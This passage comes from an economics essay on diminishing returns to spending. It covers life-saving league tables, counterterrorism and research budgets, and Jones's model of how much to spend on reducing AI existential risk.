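The average cost would have fallen from about $36,000 per life-year to $17,000. But the last measures in the reordered budget would have cost about $600,000 per life-year, about 35 times the new average.

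The gain from reordering depends heavily on which measures are on the list. For ten of the measures, costing $210 million a year in total, the best order raised the total from 7,645 life-years to 9,325, or 22%. Most of the increase came from giving advice to quit to the fifth of pregnant smokers who weren't already getting it from doctors.

That advice also shows a weakness in the method. It saved more money than it cost, yet many doctors didn't give it. Tengs and Graham calculated that the country could save as many lives as before while spending $31.1 billion less, which is more than the $21.4 billion total. The calculation allows this because the cheapest measures save more money than they cost. When people don't use such measures, the cost figures probably omit an obstacle, such as doctors' lack of time or patients' reluctance.

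### Savings from rules that never existed

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling checked the list against the government's decisions. She found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the EPA had never implemented 79 of those. In the larger study, nine of the ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, had never been proposed.

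Abolishing a rule can save a country money only if the rule is in force. Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed only 20 of the 185 measures were not in use at all. Heinzerling concludes that the study treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly in place although no agency required them.

She also found that some measures appeared several times with different estimates, including one for phosphorus plants that appeared five times. In the larger study, two estimates for arsenic controls at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. She argues that forecasts made before a rule takes effect tend to overstate its cost because companies later find cheaper ways to comply. The method also ignored non-fatal illness and damage to nature, and discounting made measures that prevent cancers decades later look less cost-effective.

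Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, answered Heinzerling's criticisms one by one. Her main defence was that, according to the experts consulted, some companies had controlled pollution voluntarily. She also pointed out that medical and safety measures have benefits beyond longer lives. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, objected that Tengs still hadn't said which controls companies had adopted or why they would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved.

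Heinzerling makes the stronger argument in that exchange. She is also right that the study doesn't support Graham's use of it against regulation. He told Congress that current priorities amounted to "statistical murder", but over half of the possible gain was in medicine, and less than 2% would have come from reordering the EPA's own measures.

The broader finding probably still holds. All the regulations in the study, environmental or not, accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. Without that money, on the study's figures, the other $17.3 billion would still save about a million life-years if spent on the most cost-effective measures first, because the last fifth of a budget spent in that order buys less than a fifth of the benefit. That would be two thirds more than the country was saving.

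A harder problem is that the money belongs to different people. If the government drops a rule on factory emissions, the factory's owner keeps the savings, so they don't pay for doctors to spend more time talking to smokers. The study shows how much society could gain by spending the money differently, but nobody controls all the spending that would have to move.

Economists had a similar dispute about a list of 44 federal rules that John Morrall, an economist at OMB, compiled in 1986 for *A Review of the Record*. His later paper, *Saving Lives* (Morrall 2003), examined 76 rules that the government issued between 1967 and 2001. It still found wide differences in cost-effectiveness, and rules on safety and heart disease cost less per life saved than rules on cancer. Because all 76 rules had been issued, the study partly answers the complaint about imaginary rules, but an issued rule may never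 take effect. The EPA issued a ban on asbestos products in 1989, for example, and a court overturned it two years later.

### Speed bumps and bypass surgery

Costs also vary enormously between measures in poor countries. The 2006 edition of the Disease Control Priorities project, which compared health measures for the developing world, estimated that speed bumps cost $5 per year of healthy life gained (Brown 2006, *Saving Millions for Just a Few Dollars*, Washington Post). According to a column in The Progressive Populist, an eyelid operation that prevents blindness cost $39 per disability-adjusted life year averted, and heart bypass surgery cost more than $35,000. At those prices, the money that buys one year of healthy life through bypass surgery would buy about 7,000 years through speed bumps.

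The cheapest entries in such a list deserve the most suspicion. If a researcher estimates the costs of hundreds of measures and makes random errors, the top of the ranking will include both good measures and measures whose costs the researcher badly underestimated. For example, the project also estimated that deworming children cost about $3 per year of healthy life. The charity evaluator GiveWell later found spreadsheet errors in the calculation and put the corrected figure at more than $300.

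The speed bump figure may also be too favourable. Accidents at busy junctions in Ghana fell by half after the country introduced speed bumps. But if engineers chose the junctions with the most recent crashes, some of that fall was probably regression to the mean. Even if speed bumps cost 100 times the estimate per year of healthy life, bypass surgery would still cost 70 times as much as speed bumps.

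### The same seat belt at three prices

Road safety rules illustrate diminishing returns within a single agency's work. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, list the cost per life saved of dozens of American rules. These come from the national highway safety agency, in 2010 dollars:

| Rule | Year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Safer steering columns | 1967 | $140,000 |
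| Seat belts and air bags | 1984 | $140,000 |
| Safer fuel systems | 1975 | $710,000 |
| Side-impact protection for cars | 1990 | $1.4 million |
| Side-impact protection for trucks and buses | 1989 | $3.7 million |
| Rear lap and shoulder belts | 1989 | $5.4 million |

The agency's later rules mostly cost more per life saved, although one of the cheapest came 17 years after the first. Rear belts cost almost 40 times as much per life saved as the 1984 rule, even though belts work in much the same way in front and rear seats. A likely reason is that rear seats are often empty, so each belt prevents fewer deaths.

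Seat belts on school buses are a more extreme case because fatal bus crashes are so rare. Belts on 3% of American school buses cost $1.6 million a year, or $2.8 million per life-year saved, according to the NCPA report. By these figures, belts on every bus would cost about $53 million and save roughly one child each year. If a life is worth about $7 million, all six rules in the table were worth their cost, but belts on school buses were not.

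### What homeland security would have to prevent

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased its annual spending on domestic counterterrorism by about $75 billion. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have tried to work out what this money would have to achieve to be worthwhile. Both wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours smaller government, but they state their assumptions clearly enough for others to substitute their own.

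The benefit of a security measure is the probability of a successful attack without it, times the loss from such an attack, times the share of that risk the measure removes. Since nobody knows the probability, Mueller and Stewart turn the equation around:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, assume that older measures and a more watchful public remove 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 50%. The new spending is then worth its cost only if, without any security measures, attacks would happen this often:

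| Attack | Estimated loss | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases of Islamist terrorism or planned terrorism came to light in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people. If every case would have done as much damage as the Boston bombing, preventing them all would have been worth $27 billion. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) puts the extra direct spending on homeland security between 2001 and 2011 at about $690 billion.

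The calculation has one serious weakness. The spending would pay for itself if it prevented even one nuclear attack on New York every few decades, and twelve years without such an attack are little evidence of the size of so rare a risk. Mueller and Stewart reply that a government worried about nuclear terrorism should spend the money specifically on preventing it. That is a good argument against guarding shopping centres, but it doesn't establish how large the nuclear risk is.

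The measures that make up the total also differ widely in cost-effectiveness. Stronger cockpit doors seem to be worth their cost. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would be justified if it removed 90% of the risk of an attack like September 11 that would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI programme, but Mueller and Stewart judge that they add almost no protection. Similarly, a study of shopping centres found that the cheapest measure, encouraging people to report suspicious packages, reduced risk by 60%, while expensive bag searches reduced it by 15%.

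Some security measures may increase the total number of deaths. Delays at airports lead some travellers to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying, and one estimate puts the extra road deaths at 500 or more a year. Cato Institute (2022) estimated that domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent 4,800 terrorism deaths a year to justify its cost, with each life valued at $15 million. Terrorists were killing about a dozen people a year in the United States.

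### Attackers choose their targets

In 2010 a National Research Council committee praised the Department of Homeland Security's analysis of natural hazards but found none of its terrorism analysis adequate. Terrorism is harder to analyse than natural hazards partly because terrorists respond to defences. A terrorist who sees guards at one station, for example, can go to another.

Suppose a city has ten equally valuable sites. An attack on an unguarded site succeeds 80% of the time, and an attack on a guarded site succeeds 20% of the time. The effect of adding guards depends on whether the attacker picks a site at random or looks for an unguarded one:

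| Sites guarded | Success rate if the attacker picks at random | Success rate if the attacker looks for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | 26% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

If an attacker looks for an unguarded site, guards achieve nothing until all ten sites have them. An evaluator who studied only the guarded sites would see attacks there stop and wrongly conclude that the guards had worked. Even Gordon and Loeb's well-known economic model, which limits worthwhile spending on information security to a fraction of the expected loss, assumes in its basic form that the threat doesn't change in response to defences.

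Real attackers fall somewhere between the two columns. Some give up when their first plan becomes difficult. Others choose a less valuable target, which still reduces the damage. Terrorists who wanted to attack the American military, for example, have typically chosen recruiting offices in cities rather than well-guarded bases. But Mueller and Stewart argue that a determined terrorist who only wants to kill people can easily find another place to do it.

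This favours measures that work wherever the attacker goes. A police investigation can stop a plot against any target, while a body scanner stops only someone who tries to carry a bomb or weapon through its checkpoint. It also means a defender can't calculate the benefit of protecting a whole country by adding up the benefits measured at each site.

### Security in form and in substance

An organisation can also buy a security measure without changing how its staff work. For instance, a hospital may install software that logs who opens each patient's file, but it won't catch a snooping employee this way if nobody checks the logs.

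In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They found that having more security technology didn't directly reduce breaches, contrary to their expectation. The technology worked better in hospitals that they classified as adopting it in substance, and adopting it only in form made a breach more likely.

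These results are only suggestive, because the researchers didn't observe how staff used the technology. They used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups, and inferred the type of adoption from features such as size, age and ownership, which could affect breaches in other ways. Breaches may also drive spending, since hospitals may buy more security after an attack. Better software may also detect breaches that other software misses. But if the researchers are right, no single figure for the cost of preventing a breach would apply to every hospital, even if all of them bought the same software.

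### Beyond the scale anyone has tried

A league table usually gives a measure's average cost at the scale studied. When Tengs wrote her report, hospitals screened about 80% of black newborns for sickle cell disease, at $236 per life-year. Emission controls at phosphorus plants bought about three days of life for $45,000. She calculated that moving this money to screening could pay for the other 20% of those newborns and save 192 life-years.

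The calculation assumes that the last babies cost no more to reach than the first, though they may have been born in remote places or in hospitals without the right equipment. Even at ten times the price, screening them would cost less than $2,400 per life-year, which is still excellent value. The number of babies is the more important limit, because once all of them have been screened, spending another $45,000 on screening would add no life-years.

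The larger the proposed spending, the more it matters whether a programme can expand at the same unit cost. Mueller and Stewart cite experts who estimate that spending $2 billion on immunisation and nutrition in poor countries could save over 1.5 million lives, at about $1,300 each. Whether those programmes could expand that much at that price depends on nurses, refrigerated storage and roads, so it can't be inferred from a small programme's average cost.

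Measures also overlap, so returns can fall faster than a ranked list suggests. Suppose 100 people a year die on a road, and either crash barriers or a lower speed limit would prevent half of these deaths. Each measure would appear in a league table as saving 50 lives a year. If the government did both and they worked independently, the second would prevent only half of the remaining 50 deaths, so its cost per life saved would be twice the figure in the table.

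Returns can also rise with scale. A vaccination campaign that reaches enough people can stop a disease from spreading, and if it eradicates the disease, nobody has to pay for the vaccine again. Researchers who measured only a partial campaign would miss most of that benefit. A league table can rank only measures that already exist, so it leaves out research that might find a cheaper one.

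## Research budgets: does more money produce more useful knowledge?

Anyone can reuse the results of research, whereas a hospital has to pay for a new course of treatment for each patient. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* follows the economist Paul Romer in explaining this with a car factory. A company that builds a second factory needs new workers and machines, but it can reuse the old designs for free.

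Research is also less certain than treatment. Suppose a $50 million trial has a one in ten chance of showing that a cheap pill prevents one death per 1,000 patients. If 10,000 patients would take the pill, the trial prevents one death on average, at a cost of $50 million. If 10 million would take it, the trial prevents 1,000 deaths on average, at $50,000 each, even though nine in ten such trials would not show this benefit.

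### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates new knowledge to the effort that went into finding it. The simplest version is:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate can be that of crop yields, output per worker or the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured growth and research effort in several fields and divided one by the other. Asterisk gives these figures from their work:

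| Field | Period | Improvement | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Steady, 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Crop yields | 1969–2009 | Steady, 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | Slowing | 20-fold |

Research productivity fell by about 7% a year for chips and 5% for seeds. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in medical research, measuring progress by the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease. At 5% a year, each researcher's contribution halves every 14 years. According to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

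Productivity here means the percentage improvement per researcher, so a decline doesn't mean that today's researchers achieve less in absolute terms. One doubling of chip density in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while one in 2014 added billions.

A fuller version of the equation separates two reasons why productivity might fall:

growth rate = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

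*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level the technology has already reached, and *a* is a constant. If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly repeat each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If β is above 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. Hiring many more people this year is wasteful if λ is low. With a high β, the field slows as it advances, but an extra researcher today may still be about as useful as the existing ones. The chip figures are consistent with either a low λ or a high β.

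Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. In the flood example, each halving of the risk cost $100 million. If each halving instead cost 14% more than the last, the marginal return would fall by 56% at each step rather than 50%. Most of the decline would still come from having less risk left to remove.

### What counts as an idea

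Bloom and colleagues use results such as crop yields to infer how many new ideas researchers produce, which an article in Asterisk argues is a mistake. If scientists breed better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the scientists look unproductive.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using 45 years of data on American firms. They found that patents per unit of research have increased, while firms' growth has slowed after accounting for growth in their patents. According to Asterisk, which describes an earlier version, the average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of any increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. Breakthrough patents are those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later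 ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them.

Patent counts are also unreliable, because companies can become more or less willing to file patents without any change in how much they invent. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) repeats an old warning from the economists Adams and Griliches that scientific papers, too, are "an elastic yardstick". Slow adoption can't explain the chip figures, since companies made and sold the denser chips. The evidence against falling productivity is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for any field where researchers can measure the finished product.

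For someone who wants to reduce a risk, a measure of useful knowledge should arguably include adoption, because knowledge that nobody uses prevents no harm. But if low adoption is the main obstacle, a bigger research budget won't remove it.

In a chapter for the OECD, the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell writes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* lists some likely causes. Safety rules rarely loosen, and companies got used to answering problems with more money and staff because returns had once been good.

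*Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) disputes the newer part of this account. Bloom and colleagues had measured research effort by using a keyword search to count published clinical trials, and found a sharp rise. Durvasula and colleagues trained language models to recognise real trials from their abstracts, with error rates below 5%. They identified about 150,000 publications from 2010 to 2022 and found that the number of trials hardly changed. The keyword search had also picked up articles that only discussed trials, such as literature reviews, and the number of those had grown.

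The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Scannell also finds that the decline stopped around 2010, with a small improvement since, so in both accounts productivity has not fallen much recently. The hundredfold fall before then still needs an explanation. Part of the recent improvement is also not real, because companies have turned to rarer diseases and each new drug now has fewer potential patients.

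### What an extra $10 million produced

None of these trends shows what would have happened with a different budget. Funders give money to subjects where discoveries already look likely, so companies might have filed patents in those subjects without the funding.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses a natural experiment created by the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States. Committees of scientists score grant applications, and separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, fund the best-scoring ones until their money runs out. One institute may fund an application with a score that another would reject, so some research areas get more money than others of similar promise. To trace the effect on companies, the researchers linked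 grants to the scientific papers they supported, and those papers to the patents that cite them.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 more company patents according to one version of a study, and 3.1 more according to the version summarised in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015). That is $3.2 million to $4.3 million of public money per patent. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* (2018), the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette points out that the study found no measurable crowding out, meaning cuts by companies to their own research in response to the public funding. She adds that the true return could be higher, since firms also use work they don't cite, or lower, since some cited papers had no real influence.

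Most of the benefit reaches companies indirectly. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation policy, describes an analysis of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. It found that 8.4% of the grants directly produced a patent, while 30.8% produced research that company patents cited. An evaluation that counted only the grant holders' own patents would therefore miss most of the benefit.

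### The grants that a smaller budget would have cut

In 2025, Azoulay and three other economists, including Matt Clancy, tried to work out which medicines might not exist if the NIH had been 40% smaller. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old peer review scores to find the grants a smaller NIH would have rejected between 1980 and 2007, then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved this century.

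More than half of the drugs had such a link, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* reports that these drugs include the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada.

The strength of the link matters a great deal. Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research* gives the following figures for 557 drugs:

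| Type of link in the drug's patents | Any NIH grant | A grant that would have been cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cites research from the grant | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Acknowledges the grant's support directly | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Of the drugs that cite NIH research, 87% cite at least one grant that would have been cut. If each drug's patents cited four NIH grants picked at random, the chance that at least one fell in the bottom 40% would also be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). The figure could therefore be just as high if every drug had several sources to draw on and did not need any particular one.

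The study shows that companies use research from low-scoring grants. It can't show how many drugs would have been lost to a budget cut, because another funder might have paid for the work or someone else might have made the same discovery a few years later. The study's figure could also understate the damage from a cut, because it leaves out vaccines and biological drugs.

We learn about the marginal return from grants ranked near the bottom. If committees could rank applications perfectly, those grants would produce much less than the ones at the top. But *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* notes that while the average marginal return to science seems considerable, how much it varies across researchers is largely unknown.

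Comparisons of large and small grants suggest diminishing returns for individual scientists. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied researchers funded by Canada's science council and found that scientific impact rose only weakly with funding, so researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar. They measured impact using publications and citations, which favour cheap work. A chemist can publish several papers for the price of one large animal experiment, but the experiment may still be worth the money.

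### Paying scientists to change subject

A funder with a new priority usually has to attract scientists who are working on something else. Kyle Myers, a Harvard economist, measured how much this costs by studying NIH calls for research on particular topics. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, he compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier abstracts. Few matching words meant that a scientist would have had to make a large change of topic.

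The 2018 working paper version of *The Elasticity of Science*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's post *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version (Myers, 2020) also finds large switching costs, but targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

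Similar wording is only a rough measure of how similar the science is, and Myers studied established researchers in biomedicine. Students who haven't yet chosen a subject presumably cost less to attract, but they need years of training, so a funder who wants results soon has to pay more for established researchers.

### When the NIH budget doubled and then stalled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion. Congress then stopped increasing the budget, and inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a fifth over the next decade. Universities had built laboratories and hired scientists during the boom, and those scientists kept applying for grants. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30% at the start of the 2000s to about 20% in 2006.

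Because grants last several years, funding for new ones can fall sharply when a research budget stops growing, even if the budget isn't cut. Suppose every grant runs for four years and the budget has grown by 15% a year to reach $10 billion. About $3 billion of that pays for new grants and the rest continues old ones. If the budget stays at $10 billion the following year, new grants can be funded only with money from grants that have just ended. Those grants began when the budget was much smaller, so they free up just $2 billion. Funding for new grants therefore falls by a third in a single year.

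Even short gaps in funding can push people out of science. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* uses tax and university records to follow people whose laboratory depended on a single major NIH grant. When the money stopped for more than 30 days, their chance of no longer working in the United States rose by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of that increase seems to come from people who left the country permanently.

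If trained people leave, some of the benefit of earlier spending is lost. The same total might therefore achieve more if funding grows steadily than if it booms and then stalls, although no experiment has compared the two.

### Covid vaccines

Large, fast spending can still work well. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which eventually committed about $18 billion to Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first ones that December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

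Much of the US government's spending on Covid-19 vaccines went toward getting them sooner. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and builds a factory only when it knows that the vaccine works. The government paid for factories and doses in advance, so companies could do these steps at the same time. It also backed several vaccines at once. If each of six candidates has an even chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all six fail is 1 in 64. Pfizer took no government money for development, but it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

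The scientists could also build on years of earlier work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation, and others had developed fatty particles to carry it into cells. Research on the related virus MERS had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Governments had set up networks of clinics for HIV research, and these were ready to run large trials. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work and billions of dollars, because nobody has solved the underlying scientific problem.

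Estimates of the deaths that Covid vaccines prevented range from 2.5 million by late 2024 to more than 14 million in the first year alone. Vaccines would have arrived eventually without Warp Speed, so the programme's benefit is only the deaths prevented by having them sooner. If those were 5% of the lowest estimate, or 125,000 deaths, the programme cost $144,000 per death prevented. That figure excludes the cost of giving the injections and other governments' spending, but it is a tiny fraction of the value of a statistical life that American regulators use.

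### Why each doubling may buy the same

The Covid funders knew roughly how to make a vaccine, but funders often have no idea whether a problem will take $1 million or $1 billion to solve. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate returns when funders know this little.

He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves it completely. If we don't know even the rough size of *D*, it seems reasonable to treat every tenfold range as equally likely to contain it. If *x* is the least the solution could plausibly cost and *y* is the most, then:

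chance of success after spending *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose the answer could cost anything from $100,000 to $10 billion, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the five tenfold ranges then has a 20% chance of containing the actual cost. Doubling the budget anywhere within these limits covers about 30% of a tenfold range, so it raises the chance of getting the answer by about 6 percentage points.

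| Total spending rises | Added chance of success | Added chance per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| From $1 million to $2 million | 6 points | 6 points |
| From $10 million to $20 million | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| From $100 million to $200 million | 6 points | 0.06 points |

The last doubling of research spending produces as much benefit as the first but costs 100 times more, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns. The marginal return is proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is total spending, so it halves whenever total spending doubles.

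Those are the chances before anyone starts work. If the first $100 million fails, we learn that *D* is in one of the top two ranges, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. The chance rises after a failure because the model assumes that $10 billion would certainly be enough. If we had started with a 50% chance that the problem was impossible, the chance after the same failure would be only about 4%.

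The argument also extends to whole fields. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Scientists who start with the easiest solve ten problems for $10 million, twenty for $110 million and thirty for $1.11 billion. Each batch of ten costs ten times as much as the last. Cotton-Barratt shows that returns stay roughly logarithmic if scientists choose problems by value for money instead. If they work on everything at once, returns can fall somewhat more slowly. In one of his examples with 100 problems, doubling the total effort cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2.

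If a field's funding grows exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, it should progress at a constant pace. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) finds some support for this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved each year has also stayed fairly steady. The chip figures fit too, if we count each doubling of density as one unit of progress.

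Some of this evidence is weak. Scientists may recognise a similar number of discoveries as first-rate each year only because prizes and textbook space are limited. New fields may also behave differently. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler which suggests that the number of leading contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If progress followed the square root of spending, going from $100 million to $200 million would buy ten times as much progress as going from $1 million to $2 million.

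If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra money depends heavily on how much has already been spent. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvable problems differ less in difficulty than people think. If doubling the money for one problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times its current resources, for the same chance, and few problems are that hard. Spending can vary much more than difficulty, so the logarithmic rule favours neglected problems, which is why some funders of AI safety research use it.

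Money for research that somebody would eventually do anyway mainly makes the discovery happen sooner. Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which medical research funding grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Under logarithmic returns, each 3% increase in total resources then adds about 18 days of healthy life expectancy. To value an extra grant today, we would have to compare progress in every future year with and without the grant.

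### When doubling the budget doesn't double the effort

In these equations, *z* is useful effort, which money can't always buy. Doubling the budget of a field short of researchers mostly raises pay at first, as in the region short of nurses. Training takes years, and Myers's results suggest that recruiting from other fields is expensive. So *z* may not double until long after the budget does, unless AI systems can do part of the work.

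Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs four years of sequential steps and six years of work that a team can divide up. Doubling the team shortens the project from ten years to seven, and a team ten times larger finishes in 4.6 years, but no team can finish in less than four. Warp Speed could build factories during the trials, but it couldn't design a vaccine before anyone had the virus's sequence, and researchers still had to wait for enough trial participants to catch Covid.

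Returns also fall faster than the logarithmic rule predicts if the easiest problems are the most valuable. Cotton-Barratt assumes no strong link between value and difficulty, but accepts that this is sometimes wrong. Returns also won't be smooth in a field where one discovery is far more important than all the others.

Other problems require a minimum amount of spending, like the flood wall that is useless when half built. If astronomers can answer a question only with a $1 billion telescope, doubling a $10 million budget adds nothing to the chance of success. Once the telescope is built, the logarithmic rule might still describe the returns to spending on analysis, if nobody knows how much analysis the answer will require. A funder with only $10 million would do better to pool it with others or choose a different question.

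## Economic models of how much to spend on AI risk

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that past spending prevented, so economists assume a curve for how risk responds to spending. They then assign a value to human life and calculate the point beyond which another dollar of spending would bring less than a dollar of benefit. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but choosing the curve is hard because nobody knows the productivity of safety research, meaning how much risk each unit of it removes.

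### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity that year. Jones points out that many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large as the risk from the pandemic.

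American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year of GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is 5–6% of income a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so how much a government should spend also depends on how much its spending would reduce the risk.

Jones's model deals with this by letting one typical person divide income *y* between consumption and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

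u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much spent on safety as on consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a simple formula:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life

The left side is the share of income spent on safety, *s*, divided by the share left for consumption. Jones expresses the value of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Average American consumption is $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Because the three factors are multiplied, even a high risk justifies no spending if the spending doesn't reduce it.

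To calculate the optimum more carefully, Jones needs a full risk function. He uses an exponential curve with a floor:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α*N* sets how fast the removable part shrinks. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the country has ten years to spend. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years therefore adds up to a tenth of a year's GDP. Some arithmetic with the formula shows how fast the returns diminish:

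| Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk | Fall bought by the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.033 points |
| 5% | 0.85% | 0.025 points |
| 10% | 0.75% | 0.018 points |
| 16% | 0.66% | 0.012 points |

Jones calculates that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, or to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

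The optimal budget can be small either because spending works very well or because it works badly. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the optimum would fall to 12.5%, because the country could remove most of that risk for less. If a year's GDP removed only 20%, the optimum would also fall, to 7.2%, because each dollar spent on safety would achieve less.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. For instance, the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

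The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. Jones's approximate condition for this is:

ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the number of years. The willingness to pay is what removing all the removable risk would be worth, in years of income. Jones gets about 0.6 for the baseline. A 40-year-old American will have 30 of an expected 40 years left when the risk arrives, so the value of life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting lowers it to about $6.8 million, or 120 years of consumption, and half a percent of that is 0.6 years. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, far above the cutoff.

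### The 37% limit

A well-known result from information security provides a check on these numbers. In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied how much a company should spend on protecting its data. For two common families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they found that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without protection.

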